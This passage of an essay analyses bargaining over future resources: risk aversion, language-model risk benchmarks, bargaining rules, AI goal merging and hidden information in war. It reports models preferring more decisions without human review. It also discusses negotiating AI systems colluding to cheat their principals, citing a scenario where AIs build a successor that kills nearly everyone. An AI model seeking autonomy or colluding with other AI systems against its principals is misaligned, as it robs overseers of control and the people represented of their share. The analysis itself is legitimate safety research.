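Uncertainty can also help two linear actors if they care about different outcomes. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben will each own 50 units whatever happens. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is right. He sells her all 50 of the units he would own if it is, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, and her expected impact nearly doubles,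 from 545 to about 1,040. But this trade is over whether a theory is true, and it wouldn't help two powers who each want as much as possible in every outcome.

Tomasik's brain-builder, whose values grow with the square of its resources, would turn down an even split. At even odds of winning all 10,000 units, it would want about 7,071 to settle, since 7,071² is half of 10,000². Two such agents would want over 14,000 units between them, so they would gamble. A rival with logarithmic values could still make a deal with one of them by giving up 7,071 units, because it would keep nearly 3,000 and needs only 100, and the agent that likes risk most would get the largest share.

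A deal can still be possible when the two sides disagree about the odds. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, each needs at least 3,981 units to accept a deal, so an even split satisfies both, even though their estimates add up to 1.8. If each puts its own chance above about 0.92, each needs more than half, so no split satisfies both. With linear values and no costs of war, this happens as soon as both sides put their own chances above 0.5.

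If the powers are risk-averse enough, they could therefore still make a deal despite ordinary over-confidence, but not if both were almost certain of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites a study of college debaters who put their own chances of winning at about 65 percent on average, close to the figure for the language models in its own experiments. Two powers with logarithmic values and that degree of confidence would each want only 398 units. However, the debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so some of them were probably almost certain of winning.

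### Whether real actors are this cautious

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), Thornley and MacAskill suggest that risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. Someone with a comfortable life has little to gain from ruling the world and a lot to lose by trying. But most people would also have almost no chance of success, and many would think it wrong to try, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from risk aversion. The people who do get a real chance may also be less cautious than most, since cautious people rarely reach that position.

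Even cautious people may have linear wants once they have met their basic ones. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought observes that people quickly run out of ordinary comforts to buy, and the very rich can then spend on wants that take much longer to satisfy. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to themselves.

Suppose each of a leader's first 10 units is worth 100 points to him, because those units keep his people safe and fed, and every later unit is worth 1 point. At even odds, a gamble between 1 unit and 10,000 is worth 5,545 points on average. A guaranteed 4,555 units would be worth the same to him. Two such leaders would need 9,110 units between them, leaving a surplus of 890, about 9 percent of the total. If the loser could count on keeping 10 units, that surplus would vanish, because those basic needs would no longer be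 at stake.

So people's willingness to buy house insurance is weak evidence of how they would divide galaxies. A house is a large part of what its owner has, and losing it threatens the owner's basic wants. Whether a state would take a guaranteed share rather than risk a fight also depends on who makes the decision. A government whose citizens mostly want safe and comfortable lives might gladly accept a modest guaranteed share, but one with a universal ideology might value the last galaxy as much as the first, because each is another place to put that ideology into practice.

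Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain can matter for the same reason. People who bargain today might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are enormously rich, those wants are already met, and their linear wants are much harder to satisfy. This is another reason to expect early deals to be easier, but people could later regret what they gave up.

### How AI models treat gambles

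An AI system's attitude to risk matters whether it has its own aims or bargains for a principal. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount and an even gamble, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. Newer models were mostly closer to risk-neutral. When the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, the switching point for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral given the spacing of the offers. The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's average payoff and pick the larger amount.

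The leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. In the largest gamble, an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8 percent of the average payoff to avoid the risk. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent. An actor with logarithmic values would give up about 13 percent, so these models' caution is roughly in the range Forethought's argument needs. But the money was imaginary, and the better outcome was only three times the worse one, compared with 10,000 times in Forethought's example.

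Another scenario is closer to a contest for power. The researchers told each model that it was an AI system choosing between two sets of rules. One let it make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, and the other gave it an even chance of making 80 or 10 without review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a sure 34 because the gamble averaged 45. Claude Opus 5 accepted a sure 14, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

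Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer. If this explanation did, Opus 5 was uninterested in power rather than cautious about it, and a system like that wouldn't compete for resources. The two models that treated autonomy as something to maximise are a better guide to how a rival with its own aims might behave, and they were risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

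Models also differed in how they chose for someone else. With tokens that bought nothing, Opus 5 switched to the sure amount at 7.98 when choosing for a person and at 9.10 when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases. Two governments with identical interests could therefore accept different shares because they delegated the bargaining to different models.

Developers have some control over how risk-averse an AI system is. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make AI systems risk-averse on purpose, so that people could afford to pay a misaligned system not to rebel. They recommend *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which an amount x has the value −e^(−αx) and a higher α means more caution.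 At α = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about as much as a guaranteed $38, and beyond a thousand dollars or so, more money adds almost no value.

A system with these values would settle for much less than one with logarithmic values. If we measure α per unit instead of per dollar and apply it to Forethought's example, a system with a 99 percent chance of winning would accept about 462 guaranteed units, while one with logarithmic values would require 9,120.

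Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this attitude into four models by describing a character who has it. After training, two models from Google's Gemma family behaved nearly as they did when given the description directly, while two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when the choices were close. As a side effect, all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This could matter in a bargain over the distant future, because an impatient system has more reason to take what it can get now.

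This helps mainly with AI systems that people train themselves. It is less likely to help between rival states, since a state that wants the best possible terms has little reason to build a negotiator that settles for 5 percent when it is almost certain to win.

### Two veils of ignorance

The argument resembles an idea in moral philosophy, that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they didn't know how the rules would affect them. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in a society. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains that such an observer, if they maximise expected well-being, would give everyone equal weight and choose the society with the highest average. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also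 imagined people choosing from behind a *veil of ignorance*, but argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off.

If we treat each power as one person with logarithmic values, Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's people would both divide the 10,000 units evenly, whatever p is. Harsanyi's observer would do so because moving a unit from the richer side to the poorer one always adds more value than it removes. Rawls's people would do so because any other division leaves one side with less than 5,000.

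The United States and China each know which side they are on and are uncertain only about who would win, so their deal depends on the odds. At p = 0.99, the United States would demand 91 percent, while an observer behind either veil would still give it half. Even at p = 0.5, not knowing who would win doesn't make the two powers choose an even split. Each would prefer a 2 percent share to the gamble, so both could accept a very uneven one.

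Forethought calls this a partial veil, and suggests that agreements come closer to maximising welfare when the uncertainty is more symmetric. That is plausible for two powers with equal chances of winning, but they may represent very different numbers of people. Someone equally likely to be any citizen of either country would give China about four times as much as the United States, in line with its population.

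### Deciding too early

The same ignorance that makes a deal attractive also makes it hard to write a good one. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal toolkit for agreements made before advanced AI, describes how radical change gives people a reason to agree beforehand but makes it hard for them to know what they are agreeing to.

A homeowner whose house never burns down loses money on insurance, but buying it wasn't a mistake. Forethought is more concerned about signatories who later realise that their reasoning was bad from the start. Someone might sell their rights to distant resources because they can't imagine needing them, and then discover moral or personal projects that would have used them all. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation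 and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

In the model, a power that believes its values are logarithmic would accept as little as 200 units at even odds. If it later decides that its values are linear, it will see that it gave up a gamble worth about 5,000. If it had insisted on an even split, it would have lost almost nothing by the same mistake. This suggests that a power is less likely to regret sharing roughly in line with the odds than taking the smallest share that currently seems acceptable.

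One safeguard Forethought proposes is a test that parties would have to pass to show they understand the stakes. This could protect individuals, but it is hard to see who would test a great power or turn it away if it failed. Another would let courts or a trusted AI system void a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what that side could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgement alone is seldom enough. Under a resource-sharing deal, however, the winner would have an enormous incentive to claim it had been mistaken, so a rule that made deals easy to void could remove the protection the loser had bargained for.

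States could instead agree for a limited period and review the terms later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But a review helps only if the parties learn more about what they want without learning too much about who is winning. During rapid progress in AI they would probably learn both at once, and the side that had pulled ahead would demand new terms.

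Capping how much anyone can stake looks more promising. Forethought suggests that no individual should be able to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose the two powers adopted the same limit and agreed only that the winner would give the loser 10 percent of its 10,000 units. The winner would keep 9,000 and the loser would have 1,001. If each power valued resources logarithmically and had an even chance of winning, it would value this arrangement as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the uncapped gamble and 5,000 for an even split.

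The stronger side would also accept the capped deal at more lopsided odds than it would accept an even split. It would take the deal up to about a 98 percent chance of winning, because it would give up only a tenth of its winnings in return for protection against ruin. With linear values, it would refuse either deal at any odds better than even.

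## How a settlement is divided and who is left out

The gains from a settlement discussed so far come from avoiding destruction and risk. Two actors can also gain because they want different things, even if neither minds risk and a war would do them little damage. But having more ways to share a gain gives them more to argue about, and a deal that suits all the negotiators may harm people who weren't included.

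### Gains from wanting different things

Tomasik imagines a race between a faction that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to run simulations of happy lives. Paperclips need iron and carbon from planets, while the simulations need energy from stars. Suppose there are 100 planets and 100 stars, and each side values each unit of the resource it needs at 1 and each unit of the other resource at 0.2. Everything is worth 120 to each side, so a fight at even odds is worth 60 on average, before any losses. An even split of both resources is also worth 60. If the paperclip makers take every planet and the simulators take every star, each side gets 100.

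Sides that disagree about a single issue can also gain from compromise if they care about different parts of it. In another of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, so at even odds each expects 50. But the ecologists may care mostly about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals. The welfarists could then remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects the ecologists would hardly miss. Each side might value that deal at about 60.

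A *moral trade* is an exchange that people make to improve the world by their own standards. In Forethought's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Groups could also trade because one wants resources sooner or closer to home than the other does. Sometimes a single use of resources serves both groups, such as a society of blissful and wise people when one group values bliss and the other values wisdom. Groups have less to trade when they value the same thing but disagree about what to do with it. Two religions that worship different gods, for example, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

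The gains from such trades are limited when both sides have linear values. If two groups each control a galaxy, serving both sets of values everywhere at most doubles what each group gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that goods many people value a little offer much larger gains. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. If they all act alone, each fills one galaxy with copies of themselves, which counts as a value of 1. If they all switch to flourishing civilisations, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, for a total of 1,000.

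However, someone who didn't switch while everyone else did would get about 1,001. Everyone has this incentive, so the deal needs some way to make people contribute. Governments have usually used taxes. Forethought hoped that advanced AI would let people use voluntary contracts instead, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to contribute to it.

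### Rules for dividing the gains

Tomasik also considers a version of the wildlife dispute in which the ecologists are stronger. The welfarists have a 20 percent chance of winning and the ecologists have 80 percent. Let u be the value of a deal to the welfarists and v its value to the ecologists. The disagreement point is then u = 20 and v = 80, and Tomasik assumes for illustration that the best available deals lie on the curve

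v = 100 − u²/100

The welfarists won't accept less than 20, so the ecologists can get at most 96. The ecologists won't accept less than 80, so the welfarists can get at most about 44.7. Both sides prefer every deal between these limits to fighting, but self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they reach. Tomasik notes that if one side insists on a particular point in the range, the other can only accept it or lose the deal.

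The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(u − 20)(v − 80) = (u − 20)(20 − u²/100)

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

3u² − 40u − 2,000 = 0

so u = (40 + 160)/6, or about 33.3, and v is about 88.9.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The welfarists could have gained at most 24.7 and the ecologists 16, and one point on the curve gives each about 55 percent of its maximum. Of two other well-known rules, one equalises the gains and the other maximises their total.

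| Rule | What it chooses | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each side's largest possible gain | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total that both sides accept | 44.7 | 80.0 |

The utilitarian rule gives the whole surplus to the welfarists. If both sides did not have to accept the outcome, it would yield 50 and 75, which the ecologists would refuse.

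*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sets out what these rules assume. All four treat the two sides impartially and leave no gain unused. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules also assume we can compare one side's gains with the other's. If we measure the ecologists' values on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose the same deals as before, but the utilitarian rule now gives the whole surplus to the ecologists. For two AI systems with very different goals, it's hard to see what would make any one scale correct.

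Nash's rule is based on the assumption that removing options nobody chooses should not change the deal. If a law capped the welfarists at 40, Nash's deal would stay the same because it already gives them less than that. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the cap would cut their value from 33.5 to 32.1, because the most they could hope for would fall from 44.7 to 40.

Nash's rule can leave one side worse off after a discovery that expands what is possible. Imagine that two sides would get nothing without a deal. A deal could give one side everything, which it would value at 100, or the two could share and get 75 each. Someone then finds a plan worth 100 to the first side and 70 to the second. Nash's rule picks the new plan because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the second side loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would instead mix the new plan with the old ones and give each side about 77.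 The options open to AI-backed actors may grow quickly, and a side that expects to lose from a discovery has a reason to obstruct it.

A side's share can also depend on how useful it is to its rival. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maker with twice the power of a staple maker, so dividing resources by power would give them two-thirds and one-third. He then supposes that staples can be built with paperclips inside. If material made into these staples also yields half as many paperclips as it would if used only for paperclips, Nash's rule would give the staple maker half the resources. The paperclip maker would end up with three-quarters of the largest possible number of paperclips, more than the two-thirds it could expect from a fight.

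### When standards of fairness clash

Two companies might separately train AI systems to bargain for them, each using a standard of fairness it sincerely believes in. Stastny and colleagues tested what could happen with small learning systems. In one game, two systems each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A system trained to maximise the total chooses B, while one trained to favour equality chooses S. When these two play each other, both get nothing, though both would have done better if they had shared either standard. If they had let a coin toss that both could see decide between B and S, they would have got 3 and 1.5 on average, which also maximises Nash's product.

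In another game, two systems moved around a grid to collect coins. Some coins required both systems and benefited one more than the other, while others were for one system alone. A score of 1 meant perfect cooperation by at least one of the standards of fairness, and 0 meant cooperation had collapsed. Systems trained separately to the same standard scored 0.82 or 0.95. With different standards, the score was 0.12 in one pairing and 0.92 when the systems swapped roles. A likely reason for the difference is that conflicting standards do little harm if each side asks for less than the other is willing to give. The systems also punished cheating, and sometimes mistook behavior that was fair by the other's standard for cheating.

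More flexible systems did better. Before punishing the other side, they checked whether it was following a different acceptable standard, and switched standards if it was. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making one system flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making only the other flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible system that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's standard, so each company has some reason to build a stubborn system and hope its rival builds a flexible one.

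The systems in these experiments were far simpler than today's language models and couldn't discuss their standards. Discussion should make a clash easier to notice, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of being stubborn.

### Merging two sets of goals

Two AI systems might avoid such clashes by merging. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares their choice between trading and merging to the one two companies face. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting their managers to act in the owners' interests. AI systems might find merging more attractive if they could build a successor with exactly the goals they had agreed on.

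LessWrong's page *values handshakes* quotes an example of a value handshake from the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI system from Earth that wants paperclips meets one from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. Both agree that the paperclip system would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a single system that aims for a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. If some materials were better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, the merged system could use each for what suited it best, with no need to trade. It could also present a united front to any third party.

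If the two products need exactly the same materials and neither system minds risk, much of this advantage disappears. Tomasik points out in a similar case that such agents value a share proportional to their odds of winning no more than a gamble for the whole, so they gain from compromise only what the war would have wasted.

Setting the successor's weights is difficult because they don't translate directly into shares of resources. Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 times the share of resources made into paperclips plus 0.4 times the share made into thumbtacks. It will make no thumbtacks, because every piece of material adds more to the total as paperclips. With equal weights, every mix would give the same total. To get a 60–40 mix, the parties would have to specify the mix itself, draw lots, or change the goals so that each extra paperclip counted for less than the last. *Toward negotiable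 reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests a small adjustment of this last kind to let two parties aim for a particular division.

Even when the available deals lie on a curve, setting each side's weight equal to its odds of victory can fail. In Tomasik's wildlife dispute, weights of 0.2 for the welfarists and 0.8 for the ecologists would give the welfarists only 12.5, so they would do better to fight, which is worth 20 to them. Nash's deal would require weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The parties should therefore agree on an outcome first and then derive the weights from it.

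Fixed weights can also be a mistake if the parties disagree about the facts. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally. No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both of them.

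Critch proves that a jointly owned machine has to change its weights as it learns, or else it leaves gains unused:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05, or nine to one, so the robot gives Alice the cake. The rule shifts control to whoever predicts better, and the shifts compound. If two parties start with equal weights and ten events happen, each of which one party had given a 60 percent chance and the other 50 percent, their weights become about 86 and 14 percent.

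Both parties accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor, though at most one of them can be right. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each gets 15 on average, less than if they had agreed to share it. People who merged their goals with those of an AI system that predicted better could gradually lose nearly all their influence under a rule they had willingly accepted. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. People who took the AI system's forecasts seriously would revise their own, and so would have less reason to make such bets.

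Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had already noticed that two AI systems might refuse to merge into a system that is rational by the usual standards of decision theory, but agree to merge into one that isn't. Critch's machine looks like an example, since its goal changes with the colour of a cake.

All of this assumes that AI systems have goals that someone could write down and combine. An online post, *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, argues that AI systems seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. It also compares reading another system's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. If that's right, AI systems may be no better at merging their goals than people are. Two developers could still write a document together and train a successor on it, but they would be relying on the training to make the successor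 follow it.

### Who pays for the agreement

A settlement has to give each party at least what it could get by fighting, so anyone who can't fight has no claim to a share. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect the parties' power, though most of us feel that everyone deserves an equal say. In his example of a dispute over wildlife, the animals have no part in the bargaining and benefit only because the welfarists care about them. If the welfarists had a 2 percent chance of winning instead of 20, Nash's rule would give them 8.9 instead of 33.3, even though the animals would have just as much at stake.

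Many of those affected by a deal over the far future could be unable to push for better treatment. Forethought observes that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. Developers could also design digital minds that never complained about how people treated them. Others who cared about these minds could bargain for better treatment, perhaps by giving up some of their stars, but only if they had any. Even a minority with representation could lose out, since the majority could ban something the minority values highly but the majority doesn't.

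Rulers could settle at their own citizens' expense. They have usually needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who could resist if a ruler gave away too much. A ruler with automated armies and factories would need them less. Two such rulers could recognise each other's control and divide the future between themselves, and both would do better than in a war. Their citizens might also escape the war, but they could lose any say in what happened after the settlement.

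AI systems could do the same to their principals. Suppose two governments each send an AI system to divide 100 units, and an honest deal would give each government 50. If both systems have aims of their own, they could give each government 10 and keep 40 each. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems from the United States and China jointly design a new AI that both countries believe will enforce peace while balancing their interests. But neither system is loyal to its own country. The new AI serves the two systems instead, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

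This story is evidence only that such a deal is conceivable. The two systems would need to discover each other's intentions and trust each other without their principals noticing, and either might do better by exposing the other. But AI systems that are unusually good at finding deals that benefit them both would also be good at finding this one.

A lasting agreement can also keep bad goals in place. A settlement would guarantee a share of the future to a cruel regime that a war might have destroyed. A jointly built enforcer could uphold that guarantee long after the people who agreed to it had died or, as with other early agreements, come to regret it.

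### Sharing power or leaving it to one victor

The alternative to a settlement may be a single victor, whose values could be just as bad and would face no competition. Forethought's essay on shared goods compares the two with a model in which people have $100 trillion to spend. They can buy basic comforts, simulations of themselves or a good that everyone values:

| Who controls the money | Basic comforts | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
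|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Everyone in the model has the same preferences, so the ruler is no more selfish than anyone else. A ruler who spends a dollar on the shared good gets only a dollar's worth of it, but when ten billion people agree to contribute together, each dollar one of them gives up brings $10 billion of spending. By the model's measure, coordination raises each person's value from 260 to 505.

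Forethought therefore tentatively favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax people for shared goods, but this depends on what people want. Someone who always spent the same fraction of their money on shared goods wouldn't spend a larger share in response to the better bargain, and if people had certain other preferences, spreading power would reduce spending on shared goods. People could also agree on something worthless or cruel.

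In the model, each person values simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so more than 5 billion people have to share control before they will fund it. A settlement between two great powers spreads power far less widely than that. Forethought thinks a ratio of a few thousand or a few million is also quite plausible, but even then two rulers who kept everything for themselves would fund none of the shared good.

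Two rulers could still be better than one for people whose needs take few resources to meet. Keeping today's population alive and comfortable would take only a tiny part of the resources of many galaxies. If each ruler independently had a 30 percent chance of caring enough to provide this, the chance that at least one would do so is 51 percent with two rulers, compared with 30 percent with a single victor. But if each ruler independently had a 30 percent chance of wanting to run a galaxy of torture, sharing power would also raise the chance of having one to 51 percent, unless the other ruler made preventing it part of the deal.

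## Hidden strength and hidden resolve

In Fearon's account, leaders often fail to find a settlement because each side has private information about its military strength or its *resolve*, meaning how much loss it would tolerate in a fight. A side that doesn't know what its rival would accept may demand too much and start a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

### Why a sensible demand can start a war

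Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1 of the prize. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. It is worth 0.45 to B if B's cost of fighting is low and 0.2 if it is high. So a low-cost B will let A have up to 0.55 of the prize, and a high-cost B up to 0.80.

| A's demand | If B's cost is high | If B's cost is low |
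|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A gets 0.55 | A gets 0.55 |
| 0.80 | A gets 0.80 | War, worth 0.40 to A |

If h is the chance that B's cost is high, the bolder demand pays when

0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) > 0.55

which means h > 0.375. At h = 0.5, the bolder demand is worth 0.6 to A on average, so A makes it, and war follows half the time. Each war wastes 0.15 of the prize, although any share for A between 0.40 and 0.55 would have left both sides better off.

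A has made no mistake here. The two sides agree about who would probably win, which is why Fearon rejects Blainey's suggestion that wars require a disagreement about relative strength. A's uncertainty about how much B minds fighting is enough. A higher cost of war would make A more careful. At a cost of 0.3, A would take the risk only if it put h above about 0.58.

A larger prize doesn't change these thresholds, because all the costs shrink together as fractions of the prize. It matters a great deal, though, when B is hiding its strength. Suppose A would win 60 percent of the time against a weak B and 40 percent against a strong one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give a condition for war that amounts to this: A makes the demand that only a weak B would accept when

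chance that B is weak > (a + b) / (0.2 + a + b)

where 0.2 is the difference between A's two chances of winning. If war costs each side 0.1, A takes the risk when it thinks B is more likely weak than strong. If war costs each side only 0.001, as in Forethought's illustration of an enormous prize, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, and A would make the demand even if it were 98 percent sure that B would respond with war.

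That assumes A is indifferent to risk. With the logarithmic values in Forethought's other example, A could keep about 9,749 of the 10,000 units after satisfying a strong B, or 9,960 after satisfying a weak one. The extra 211 units matter so little to A compared with losing everything that it would make the smaller offer only if it were more than 99.6 percent sure that B was weak. Negotiators that maximise the average payoff, as many newer language models seem to do, could therefore be much more dangerous when strength is hidden.

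### Why telling the truth does not help

A low-cost B could announce that its cost is low. But if A believed this and lowered its demand to 0.55, a high-cost B would make the same announcement, because it would keep 0.45 instead of 0.20. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.80. Fearon proves more generally that A will make the same demand whatever B says, as long as announcements don't themselves change either side's payoff and A doesn't choose its demands at random.

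He finds the same problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he was hiding how firmly Germany supported Austria. The British foreign secretary may not have realised that Germany needed a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

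B can make its claim more believable by doing something that a high-cost B would not want to copy. Wasting resources may not work. Suppose the two sides would settle in the middle of the bargaining range if they both knew B's cost. A low-cost B would get 0.525 and a high-cost B would get 0.40, so a high-cost B could gain 0.125 by pretending to have a low cost. A low-cost B would have to waste at least that much to prove itself, which would leave it with no more than 0.40, less than it would get by fighting.

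Mobilising troops can work when waste doesn't, because it might start a war, which a high-cost B has more reason to fear. In this example, though, the mobilisation would need about a 39 percent chance of starting a war before a high-cost B would stop copying it. Fearon therefore concludes that a rational state may run a real risk of war just to show that it would fight. He suggests that a small nation may even fight a losing war against a large one to show others that it is hard to subjugate, and that a rising power may fight to prove that it is stronger than people think.

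### Proof of strength and the meaning of silence

If B could prove that its cost was low, A would demand only 0.55 from it. A would also take silence as a sign that B's cost was high and demand 0.80, which a high-cost B would accept. There would be no war, even though a high-cost B never revealed anything.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the result *unravelling*. *Silence is Safest* (2018) uses companies to explain it. The company with the best news publishes it, so investors know that the silent companies have worse news. The company with the second-best news then has a reason to publish too, and so on until investors can infer every company's news.

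However, a low-cost B gains nothing from its proof in this example. It gets 0.45 from either a war or the settlement, because A uses the proof to work out the least that B would accept. If B loses even a little by producing the proof, it will stay silent and there will be a war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies dealings of this kind, in which a party that learns the other's secret leaves the other with no surplus. A party can even be worse off with evidence to show than with none.

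A could solve this by promising beforehand to take only 0.50 from a B that proves its cost is low. B would then get 0.50 instead of 0.45. At even odds, A would expect 0.65 instead of 0.60. But the promise has to be binding, because A would do better to demand 0.55 once it has seen the proof.

Unravelling can also fail if A doesn't know whether B can prove anything, since silence might only mean that B has no proof. It can also fail if B doesn't know how A would react. Evidence of a powerful new weapon could deter a rival that preys on the weak, but it could provoke one that fears being overtaken.

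Proving a military advantage can also weaken it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon notes that Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused to make any real concessions. Japan couldn't simply say that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them prepare.

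### Disclosure in return for a promise

Japan's problem might have been solvable if Russia could have made a binding promise not to use what it learned. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies such agreements, in which one side reveals its secrets only if the other has already committed not to exploit them.

In the main example, A doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is B's weak point. A won't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. But if B lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

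Suppose that a strong B would win a war 60 percent of the time and a weak B 40 percent, that each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and that B would lose another 0.2 in a successful sneak attack. If a strong B admits the inspectors, A will offer it 0.5, which is what it would expect from a war, and then attack the weak point. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out. If A thinks B is probably weak, it offers 0.3, and a strong B fights.

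Under conditional disclosure, B admits the inspectors only after A has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning. A strong B then gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting.

The general result depends on strong assumptions:

- Each side adopts a rule that determines what it will do and what it will reveal, depending on the other side's rule.
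- Each side can read the other's rule, and neither can depart from its own.
- Each side can prove its private information and cannot fake it.
- Both start with the same beliefs about what the private information might be.
- Both can see and trust the same random signal, such as a public coin toss.

Given these assumptions, a feasible outcome can be reached in *equilibrium*, where neither side would gain by changing its rule alone, if it gives each side at least as much as that side could get while the other punished it and revealed nothing. This includes outcomes with no waste. Each side's rule is to reveal its information and cooperate if the other has adopted the matching rule, and otherwise to reveal nothing and punish.

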